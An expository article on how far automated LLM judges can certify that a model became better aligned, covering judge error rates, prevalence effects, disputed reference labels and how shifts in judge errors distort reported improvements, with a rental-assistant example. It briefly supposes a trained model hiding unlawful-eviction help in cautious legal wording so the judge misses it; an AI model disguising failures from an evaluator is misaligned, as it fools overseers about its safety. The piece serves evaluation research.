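# How far automated AI judges can certify that a model has become better aligned

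## What an automated judge does, and what certifying an improvement requires

An automated judge is a language model that scores another model's output against a stated criterion. Developers either prompt a general-purpose model to do this or fine-tune one on examples of grading. They commonly use judges to check whether a model has become better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving people less often or no longer helping with harmful requests. They train a baseline model further, give the baseline and the trained model the same prompts, and have the judge score both sets of answers. If the trained model's answers score better, the developers report an improvement.

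Automated judging is now routine. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls language-model judges the primary way of evaluating safety at scale. But a better score only means that the judge's verdicts were more favourable. Developers want to report that the trained model behaves better, and concluding that from the score takes several inferences.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

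*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a model and a rubric. The rubric is a written grading scheme with explicit criteria for each possible score. For example, a developer might want an assistant that answers questions about renting a home to stop helping landlords evict tenants unlawfully. The judge receives a landlord's question, the assistant's answer and a criterion, such as whether the answer gives practical help with an unlawful eviction. In a behavioural audit, where one model converses with the target model in invented scenarios, the judge receives the whole transcript.

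*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists scores, labels, rankings, preferences and written rationales among the outputs a judge can give. The important ones for alignment are a binary verdict (failure or no failure), a score on a scale, and a preference between two answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes typical prompts for judges. For a single answer, the judge is asked to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For two answers, the judge may only pick one or call a tie.

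These outputs are not interchangeable, because a failure rate needs a yes-or-no verdict on every answer. Evaluators can turn scores into verdicts by setting a cut-off, such as counting every answer at 4 or below as a failure, but the failure rate then depends on the cut-off. Preferences can't give a failure rate, because the judge may rightly prefer the trained model's answer even when both answers fail, for example by explaining how to change the locks while the tenant is at work.

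Human raters used to do most of this grading. Older automatic methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, which is of little use when harmful and harmless answers share most of their vocabulary. RAND, an American research institute, says that naive metrics of this sort or the cost of human graders often hold up open-ended evaluation. According to Dev and colleagues, automated judges are orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than human graders, even non-expert ones. Because the criterion is ordinary text, a developer can change what the judge looks for by rewriting a paragraph.

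The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, also credits automated grading with consistency across models, but warns that automation pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a machine can easily score whether an answer mentions eviction law, but not whether it would help a particular landlord break that law. The guide deals mainly with capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. A claim that a model has become better aligned is a claim about propensity, so the guide's advice on judges applies to it only by analogy.

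### Measuring the judge

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct for each answer. These labels usually come from trained human raters who follow a written rule. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine, in which several people rate each item, the evaluators merge the ratings into one label, and high agreement between label and judge counts as a sign of a good judge. The paper also points out that items or criteria may be ambiguous. Two careful lawyers can disagree over whether a paragraph about changing locks helps with an unlawful eviction, and merging their ratings hides the disagreement without settling it.

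Evaluators estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which consists of outputs that have both a reference label and a judge verdict. Suppose the set holds 100 of the rental assistant's answers. "Positive" here means that the answer shows the failure, so a positive verdict flags the answer.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure by reference label | 16 | 4 | 20 |
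| Acceptable by reference label | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

All the common measures of a judge come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | verdicts that match the reference label, out of all verdicts | 88/100 = 88% |
| Sensitivity (also recall, or true-positive rate) | flagged failures, out of all failures | 16/20 = 80% |
| Specificity | passed acceptable answers, out of all acceptable answers | 72/80 = 90% |
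| False-positive rate | flagged acceptable answers, out of all acceptable answers; equals 1 − specificity | 8/80 = 10% |
| Precision | real failures, out of all flagged answers | 16/24 = 67% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.65 |

Kappa adjusts the judge's agreement for matches expected by chance. If the judge flagged 24% of answers at random and 20% were failures, its verdicts would be expected to match on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656 of answers. The observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65.

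Papers differ in which outcome they call positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct answer positive, so its sensitivity is the specificity in the table above, and its specificity is the table's sensitivity.

The true failure rate in the example is 20%, and the reported failure rate, the share of answers that the judge flags, is 24%. The judge makes twelve mistakes, but the four failures it misses offset four of its eight false flags, so the reported rate is only four points too high. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a judge that passed every answer without reading it would still be 80% accurate, with a J and a kappa of zero.

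Some of the measures also depend on how common failures are. If the same judge grades 1,000 answers of which only 20 are failures, it still catches 16 of them, but it wrongly flags 98 of the 980 acceptable answers. Precision drops from 67% to 14% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.21, while J stays at 0.70. This matters particularly for alignment because successful training makes failures rarer.

For this reason *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity (0.85 in the example) and always ranks judges in the same order as J. When a judge has the same two error rates on both models being compared, J is also the fraction of the true difference between the models that appears in the judge's scores. The paper also rejects kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, when the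 aim is accuracy against a known truth. That objection is strong where the truth is known, but where the reference label is itself a compromise between raters who disagreed, agreement may be all that anyone can measure, and even a high J reflects whatever is arbitrary in the labels.

### What a certificate claims

To certify an improvement is to declare it real under a rule that limits how often the declaration is wrong. For the rental assistant, the claim might be that the trained model helps with unlawful evictions at least 3 percentage points less often than the baseline model, on questions that landlords in England ask in English. In symbols, let F_B and F_T be the true failure rates of the baseline and the trained model, D = F_B − F_T the true improvement, and m the margin. The rule must then satisfy

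P(certify | D ≤ m) ≤ ζ,

where ζ is the risk of a wrong certificate that the evaluators accept, often 5% or 2.5%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification of a single model as a test of the hypothesis that its failure rate is at or above a tolerated limit. The model is certified only if the data reject that hypothesis. The chance of withholding a certificate from a model that deserves one depends on the test's statistical power. An improvement involves two models, and meeting a limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A model whose failure rate falls from 60% to 40% has improved but still misses a limit of 25%, while one that stays at 20% meets the limit without improving.

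*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference of no practical importance, and requires evaluators to fix it before they see the data. Evaluators who choose it afterwards can pick one that their result clears. Suppose that the estimated improvement is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 16. The developer can certify the improvement if the margin is 3 points but not if it is 5, although in both cases the data show that the trained model is better by some amount. If the interval ran from −2 to 12, the developer could not certify an improvement. Nor could it claim that the models are alike, since an interval containing zero is no evidence of equality.

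A lower failure rate can also come with too large a loss of helpfulness. For example, an assistant that refuses every question about evictions never helps with an unlawful one, but it also never helps with a lawful one. Developers can guard against this by adding a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss of helpfulness in the trained model is smaller than a set margin.

All of this concerns true failure rates. A better judge score is a much weaker finding. For example, the trained model might still fail on 20 answers in 100 but now wrap its help in cautious legal language, so that the judge catches 10 of the failures instead of 16. If the judge still wrongly flags 8 acceptable answers, the reported failure rate falls from 24% to 18% even though tenants are no safer.

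*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), on language models in medicine, offers two competing explanations for a measured safety gain: either the model's behaviour changed, or the gain reflects how the judge is calibrated. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) states the general point: "A judge score is not a property of the target model alone." The score also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, where the reference labels draw the line between safe and unsafe, and how disputed outputs are treated. A developer who changes any of these between the two measurements can produce a measured improvement without changing the model.

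### From the judge's accuracy to a claim about the model

The inference from a validated judge to a broad claim of better alignment runs through five statements:

1. The judge is accurate on a validation set.
2. It is as accurate on the outputs of both models under comparison.
3. The reported difference between the models reflects a true one.
4. The difference holds for new prompts in the same setting.
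5. It holds in other settings.

A setting is the combination of task domain, language and legal system in which evaluators run a test. Each statement needs its own evidence.

Accuracy on a validation set is the easiest claim to support. Evaluators collect reference labels, run the judge and fill in a table like the one above. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for a representative sample. The sample also needs enough failures to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. If the judge catches 16 of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%.

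Showing that the judge is equally accurate on both models is harder, because it requires labelled outputs from each. Using the same judge and rubric throughout, as the guide also recommends, is necessary but does not make the judge's error rates equal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a measure that is valid in one condition may not measure the same thing in another, and that only a test of invariance can show that it does. For a judge, this means estimating sensitivity and specificity separately on the baseline model's answers and on the trained model's. Error rates estimated only on the baseline's answers would not include the judge's errors on the cautious legal language.

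Even with equal error rates, a reported difference may be due to chance or to how the evaluators ran the comparison. They need to keep the prompts, sampling settings and judge version the same throughout. The interval they report must also account for the limited number of test answers and the limited number of labelled answers used to estimate the judge's error rates. Judging more test answers reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of test answers.

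Inferring how a model will perform on new prompts from its results on the test prompts is the ordinary problem of generalising from a sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Training on the test prompts breaks the first condition, and trying several trained versions and keeping whichever scores best on those prompts may break it too. NIST, the American standards institute, treats performance beyond the tested items as a separate quantity, which it calls "generalized accuracy", and estimates it with statistical models that also estimate how difficult each item is.

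Extending a certificate to other settings is harder still. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step extrapolation, and they list robust performance across related problems and data distributions among its conditions. Suppose the developer wants to extend the certificate to German landlords. The trained model may behave differently in German, and the judge's error rates on German answers are unknown. German law decides which evictions are unlawful, so the raters need a new rule and the reference labels change. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy again before measuring the model.

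Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who compared such steps to the spans of a bridge because one failure can bring down the conclusion however sound the other steps are. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that two inferences can each be supported separately without being supported in sequence, because what the earlier study establishes may not be what the later one assumes. Reynolds grants that Kane's framework has room for this, but replies that looking for the weakest link assumes the steps connect, and someone has to check that they do.

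With automated judges, the gap is easy to overlook because the people who validate a judge are often not the people who use it. One team validates a judge on answers from a general chatbot. Another team sees the good accuracy figure and uses the judge to compare two versions of the rental assistant. Both teams may work carefully, but the accuracy was measured on the chatbot's answers, and neither team has labelled any of the rental assistant's answers to check whether the figure holds for them.

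## What a judge's accuracy figure shows

Developers often cite a single figure, such as 95% accuracy or 85% agreement with human raters, to show that a judge is reliable. That figure can't by itself support a claim about alignment, even when they measured it on the answers they want to judge, because accuracy depends heavily on how common failures are and the reference labels can be wrong.

### When failures are rare

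Overall accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. If π is the share of answers that are failures, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Suppose that 2% of an assistant's answers are failures, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Among 10,000 answers, the judge flags 180 of the 200 failures and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable answers. Its accuracy is 94.9%, but only 180 of its 670 flags (about 27%) are real failures, and a judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

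In this example, sensitivity has a weight of only 0.02. If the judge missed every failure, its accuracy would drop by 1.8 points, to 93.1%. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy could hardly tell a judge that finds nine failures in ten from one that finds none.

The same judge looks quite different on validation sets with other shares of failures:

| Share of failures | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa | Accuracy of a judge that never flags |
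|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 95% | 0.85 | 50% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 82% | 0.82 | 80% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 27% | 0.40 | 98% |

Precision and kappa fall as failures become rarer, as they did for the rental assistant's judge, but accuracy rises slightly. A team that measures 95% precision on a balanced validation set may therefore find that most of the answers its judge flags in practice are fine.

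It makes sense to add extra failures to a validation set, because a random sample of 500 answers would contain only about ten, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. But the accuracy and precision then apply to the enriched set, so evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity separately and calculate precision for the failure rate they expect. They should also check where the extra failures came from, since failures written for the test may be more blatant than the assistant's own and therefore easier for the judge to catch.

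### Agreement with people

The best argument for automated judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues reported this in 2023 for the strongest judge they tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions with human preferences between pairs of answers. It seems arbitrary for a developer to accept one more human rater's verdict but refuse that of a judge that agrees with the other raters just as often.

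In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 JudgeBench items in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

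On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of comparisons, excluding those that people had called a tie. Agreement that was considered good in 2023 is now ordinary, even for cheap models, and it barely distinguishes one judge from another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, matched people in 84.1% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, in 84.8%. On JudgeBench, however, Llama picked the correct answer in 66.4% of cases and Opus in 95.6%.

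Judging whether the rental assistant's answer helps a landlord break the law is closer to judging correctness, which JudgeBench measures, than to judging which of two chat answers people prefer. A developer who compared these two judges by how often they agree with people would see almost no difference, and might choose the cheaper one.

The rankings also change a great deal between benchmarks. The paper's abstract puts the largest shift at 14 places, but its tables show Llama dropping 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Chance alone could reorder many of the judges on MT-Bench, where neighbours differ by well under one point of kappa on average, but it can't explain a gap of 29 points on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores may differ when the judges can reason at length.

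The paper's most prominent finding is that kappa is far lower than raw agreement. On MT-Bench the gap is between 34 and 41 points for every judge, and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because there are three possible labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie). But with that figure, the formula for kappa gives (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.78, which is well above 0.48.

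Ties probably account for most of the rest of the gap. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 means the judge and people agree on about 65% of comparisons. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the correction for chance explains most of the gap. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with the labels on 95.6% of pairs. If chance agreement is one half, that gives a kappa of about 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90.

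An accuracy figure of 85% may describe only the cases in which people had a clear preference. Evaluators of alignment can limit their own figures in the same way, without noticing, when they drop the answers on which their raters disagreed. The judge will look more accurate, but it will still have to grade the borderline answers that the model under test produces.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main figure to report. This is poor advice for rare failures, because kappa falls so far in the table above even though the judge stays the same. Their advice to test a judge on at least two benchmarks, one built on preferences and one on correctness, is better supported by their results.

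Even when a judge agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other, its agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes it makes. When evaluators combine ratings from five people, some of the raters' individual biases cancel out, but a single judge brings the same biases to every answer it grades.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Developers sometimes justify using a judge by showing that it gives the same verdict when asked again. Norman and colleagues measured this test–retest reliability for 17 judges on MT-Bench, using a scale where 1 means perfect repeatability. They also measured position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, by showing each judge every pair of answers in both orders and recording how far the first position's share of wins was from one half.

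Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeatability of the judges, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias, at 0.192. If a developer always put the trained model's answers in the favoured position, this judge would give them roughly 69% of the wins against an equally good baseline, and would do so on every rerun. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Most judges were much less biased, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was only 0.002.

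Running every comparison in both orders shows whether a judge's verdict depends on which answer comes first. This is worth doing on the material being evaluated, because judges are less consistent on hard items. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed the verdict in about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

Verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers, seems to have become a minor problem in comparisons of this kind. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, while studies from around 2023 reported much larger effects. The paper tested only one set of instructions, and its authors warn against assuming that the bias is also gone under other instructions. Other changes in how an answer is written can still affect accuracy.

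A judge can also fail by reporting differences where there are none. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving a judge two identical answers, so the only correct verdict is a tie. The paper calls any preference "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in darkness.

One study tested two AI judges, each with a neutral and a strict instruction, on 102 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, 17 from each of six categories. For each question, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of that answer, and separately with a worse answer of similar length. To pass, a judge had to prefer one copy over the other less than 5% of the time, and the lower confidence bound on its accuracy in choosing between different answers had to be at least 75%.

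| Judge | Instruction | Preferences between copies | Correct choices | Lower bound | Ties on different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% | 78% | 1 of 204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 59% | 54% | 67 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% | 83% | 3 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79% | 75% (just under) | 14 of 204 |

All four combinations passed the test with identical answers, but both judges failed the second test under the strict instruction. Qwen2.5-32B failed mainly by calling a tie when one answer was better. A judge that always called a tie would judge every identical pair correctly, just as a judge that never flags anything has perfect specificity. Testing a yes-or-no judge on both answers known to be acceptable and answers known to be failures guards against the same problem.

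Usami and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they gave the same questions to another judge, gpt-oss-120b. It chose well between different answers, but under the neutral instruction it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. That is only 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 6%, so they did not pass the judge. They note that this doesn't show the rate is above 5%.

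A judge's overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one category. In a larger run, another judge, from the Qwen3.5 family, graded 485 new questions and passed both tests overall. Under the strict instruction, it chose correctly in 80% of comparisons between different answers. But in the category that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, it was right in only 58 of 154 comparisons, or 38%. The overall figure would have badly misled a developer who wanted the judge to detect that kind of failure.

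Averages can also make a judge look worse than it is on ordinary text. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers but preferred one answer in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Pooling the two sets gives a false-preference rate of 67%. A developer could remove almost all of these errors by filtering out blank answers before judging.

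*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a similar comparison with edited texts, testing whether judges keep their verdict when an edit changes only the wording and change it when a small edit alters the quality being judged, as a good judge should. Across seven judges and four domains, stability under harmless edits was 0.945, but responsiveness to meaningful ones was only 0.319. The judges usually detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that stated a claim more firmly. For the rental assistant, an edit of the second kind might turn "a landlord may be able to change the locks" into "a landlord can change the locks", a difference that matters a good deal to the tenant.

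An accuracy figure also applies only to the verdict format in which it was measured. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked the same judges to score answers one at a time and to compare them in pairs. When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, its scores conflicted with its choices in 23% of pairs, for example when the lower-scored answer won the comparison. Its choices also often contradicted each other, as when it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Using the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible verdict reduced the conflicts between scores and choices to 15%. A developer who validates a judge on paired comparisons should therefore validate it again before using its scores to compute a failure rate.

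### Reference labels are measurements too

So far we have assumed that the reference labels are correct. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, using measurement theory, the social-science study of how to measure abstract concepts. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the intended concept. Random errors reduce reliability, and systematic errors reduce validity. Human ratings contain both kinds of error, as do the judge's.

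Most early studies of judges relied on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure agrees with an established one. This works only if the established measure is valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found inconsistent definitions of the criteria and vague instructions to the raters. Agreement with such ratings may show little more than that the judge shares the raters' habits.

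Sometimes the judge and the human raters answer different questions. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, people looked at five summaries together and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written and grammatical sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested judges against these same ratings. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the third added a confused remark about "disfluency" to the original definition. The papers also used other scales, and had the judge rate summaries one at a time or in pairs.

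Label errors can distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when failures are rare. Suppose that human raters find all 200 failures among 10,000 answers, but also mark 2% of the acceptable answers as failures. The reference labels then contain 396 failures. A judge that made no mistakes would flag only the 200 real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 51%. A judge that reproduced all the raters' mistakes would score 100%, and a developer who compared the two on sensitivity would choose the less accurate judge.

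Having a second rater check every answer marked as a failure would remove many of these errors with little work, since there are only 396 to check. Any failures the raters missed would be harder to find. They would be among the roughly 9,600 answers marked as acceptable, and someone would have to read a large sample of those to find even a few.

More careful rating doesn't help when an answer supports more than one verdict. Suppose the rental assistant tells a landlord to "change the locks once the tenant has left". This is sensible advice if the tenant has moved out for good, but following it while the tenant is at work would be an unlawful eviction. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where one rater could reasonably give either verdict, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a later version of the paper on gold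 labels. They trace it to missing context, as here, or to a criterion that nobody has fully defined.

Most rating tasks force people to choose one verdict. Suppose ten people rate the advice about the locks. Four consider only "acceptable" reasonable, two consider only "failure" reasonable, and four could accept either. If the last four all choose "acceptable", that becomes the reference label by eight votes to two. If they all choose "failure", that becomes the label by six votes to four. The raters hold the same views in both cases, and a judge that reproduced those views exactly could still be marked wrong for choosing differently where either verdict was reasonable.

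The votes alone don't show how many people were undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' underlying views can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions specify what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable. Otherwise, they recommend asking each rater for every verdict he or she would accept, called a response set. In the example, six of the ten response sets include "failure", and the developer can decide openly whether six in ten is enough to count the answer as a failure.

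This affects which judge a developer would choose. The published version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best forced-choice agreement on rating toxic comments and Mistral Small came seventh, but Mistral Small came first with response sets.

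The measure used to select a judge also affects reported failure rates. A failure rate is the share of outputs with a given property, and one experiment tested how well judges estimate such shares. For the fluency of summaries, one common forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries 28 percentage points larger.

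An important limitation of these results is that the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who gave one verdict would also have accepted the other. They varied that assumption over the range they had measured in the judges. On the fluency task, the estimated chance that a judge who gave the negative verdict would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. If human raters are rarely undecided, or settle their doubts in much the same way as the judges, the damage will be smaller.

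The remedy takes little enough work to be worth using anyway. A developer can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both verdicts seem reasonable. For existing labels, it can ask the raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as response sets for everything. A clearer criterion would also help. The rental developer could write into the rule that advice about changing locks counts as a failure unless it says that the tenant must have moved out for good. All ten raters would then fail the advice in the example, and the developer could give a judge the same rule and hold it to that rule.

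## How judge errors enter a reported improvement

Even when the reference labels are right, the judge's mistakes affect the failure rates a developer reports. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both models being compared, they mostly shrink the reported improvement. If it makes different mistakes on each, they can make it look as if the model improved when it didn't, or hide a real improvement.

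### The reported failure rate

A judge flags failures that it catches and acceptable answers that it mistakes for failures. Let t be the true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Failures make up a share t of all answers, and the judge flags a share s of them. Acceptable answers make up the other 1 − t, and the judge flags a share f of those. Apart from sampling error, the reported failure rate p is therefore

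p = t·s + (1 − t)·f.

Suppose the baseline version of the rental assistant helps with an unlawful eviction in 20% of its answers, and the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Among 1,000 answers, the judge flags 180 of the 200 failures and 80 of the 800 acceptable answers, so the reported rate is 26%. After training, the assistant fails in 10% of its answers. The judge now flags 90 of the 100 failures and 90 of the 900 acceptable answers, so the reported rate is 18%. The developer therefore reports a fall of 8 points, when the true rate fell by 10.

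The formula can also be written as p = f + J·t, where J is Youden's J, or s − f. This is a straight line that starts at f and rises with slope J, which is why Collot and colleagues call the judge a linear filter. With the example judge, a model that never failed would still have a reported rate of 10%, and a model that always failed would have one of 90%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use this form of the formula in a method for estimating the true rate using some human labels.

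A judge's errors can make a model look worse or better than it is. If the judge has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the reported failure rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when it is above. For the rental assistant's judge, this threshold is 50%. Lee and colleagues give an example equivalent to a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 when failures are coded as positive. That judge understates the failure rate of any model that fails more than 25% of the time.

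### What a reported change consists of

For two models, each quantity needs a subscript, B for the baseline and T for the trained model (t_B and t_T are the F_B and F_T of the certification rule). To separate real change from changes in the judge's errors, imagine that the judge had graded the trained model with the error rates it has on the baseline. The reported rate would then have been t_T·s_B + (1 − t_T)·f_B. Going from the baseline's reported rate to this imaginary one gives the first term below, and going from there to the trained model's actual reported rate gives the other two:

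p_T − p_B = J_B·(t_T − t_B) + t_T·(s_T − s_B) + (1 − t_T)·(f_T − f_B).

The first term is the true change, multiplied by the judge's J on the baseline. The second is the change in the judge's sensitivity, weighted by the share of the trained model's answers that are failures, since sensitivity applies only to failures. The third is the change in the false-positive rate, weighted by the share that are acceptable.

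The table applies the formula to the rental assistant. In every row, the baseline's true failure rate is 20% and its reported failure rate is 26%. The last four columns are in percentage points.

| What training changes | New reported rate | True change × J | From sensitivity | From false positives | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fall to 10% | 18% | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Only s changes, from 0.9 to 0.6 | 20% | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
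| Only f changes, from 0.10 to 0.025 | 20% | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Failures fall to 10%, f rises to 0.20 | 27% | −8 | 0 | +9 | +1 |
| Failures fall to 10%, s falls to 0.6 | 15% | −8 | −3 | 0 | −11 |

The second row is the earlier case of cautious legal wording, where the developer reports a gain although nothing has improved. In the third row, a much smaller shift in the judge's errors produces the same false gain. For example, the assistant might have stopped mentioning locks and bailiffs in its lawful advice, so fewer acceptable answers look alarming to the judge.

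A change in a judge's false-positive rate shifts the reported failure rate more than an equal change in its sensitivity, because most answers are acceptable, and the difference grows as failures become rarer. When a model fails 2% of the time, a 30-point fall in sensitivity lowers its reported rate by only 0.6 points, but a one-point fall in the false-positive rate lowers it by almost a full point. When comparing two models, a small difference in false positives therefore deserves at least as much attention as missed failures, which developers tend to worry about when they validate a judge for a rare failure.

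In the last row, the reported fall of 11 points is close to the true fall of 10, but only because the lost sensitivity happens to make up for the shrinkage. How much of the 11 points comes from each cause depends on the order of the calculation. If the calculation applied the imaginary judge's error rates on the trained model to the baseline instead, the true change would contribute 5 points and the lost sensitivity 6. The total is the same either way, so developers who publish such a breakdown should say which model's error rates they started from.

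*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides real figures for the formula. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. If a wrong answer counts as a failure, Gemma 3's true failure rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than Qwen's. The judges estimated that it was higher than Qwen's, by 4.6 points for Mistral Large and 3.8 for Gemma 4, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

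Mistral Large caught 51% of Gemma's wrong answers and 57% of Qwen's, and it wrongly flagged 11% of Gemma's correct answers but only 5% of Qwen's. With Qwen as the baseline, the difference in sensitivity lowers Gemma's reported rate of wrong answers by 1.6 points, and the difference in false positives raises it by 4.4. Adding the tiny true difference gives an expected gap of about 2.7 points, a little over half the reported gap. Chance could account for much of the rest, since Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on a separate, smaller set of questions. On biology questions, both judges reversed a true difference of about 5 points.

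On law questions, Mistral Large got the difference between the two models almost exactly right, even though it badly underestimated both failure rates. The models failed on 67% and 69% of the questions, but the reported rates were 28% and 30%. The judge's J was below 0.2 for both models, so if its error rates had been the same for both, the difference of 2.6 points would have shrunk to less than half a point. Its error rates differed between the models, which happened to offset the shrinkage. A developer who checked only the difference against human labels would have concluded that the judge was excellent.

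### When constant errors are harmless

If both error rates are the same for the two models, the second and third terms are zero and the reported change is J times the true change. If J is positive, the model with the better reported rate is the better model, apart from sampling error. If J is zero, the reported rate is f for every model, and if J is negative, the judge ranks the models in reverse.

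A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce a false difference between their scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, is 0.6 for both, so a developer has to compare the two rates separately across systems.

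No one can show that the judge's error rates are exactly equal on the two models, but the formula can also be used to work out how much a difference between them could distort a result. The weights on the two error terms add up to one, so if neither error rate differs between the models by more than 5 points, the two terms together can't exceed 5 points. A reported fall of 8 points would then have to include a real fall, provided that J on the baseline is positive, while a reported fall of 4 points could be entirely due to the judge.

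Even constant judge errors shrink the reported difference and add noise, so the developer in the example needs about twice as many prompts as with a perfect judge to show that the assistant improved at all. For certifying an improvement by some margin, the shrinkage is at least conservative, because the true improvement is larger than the reported one.

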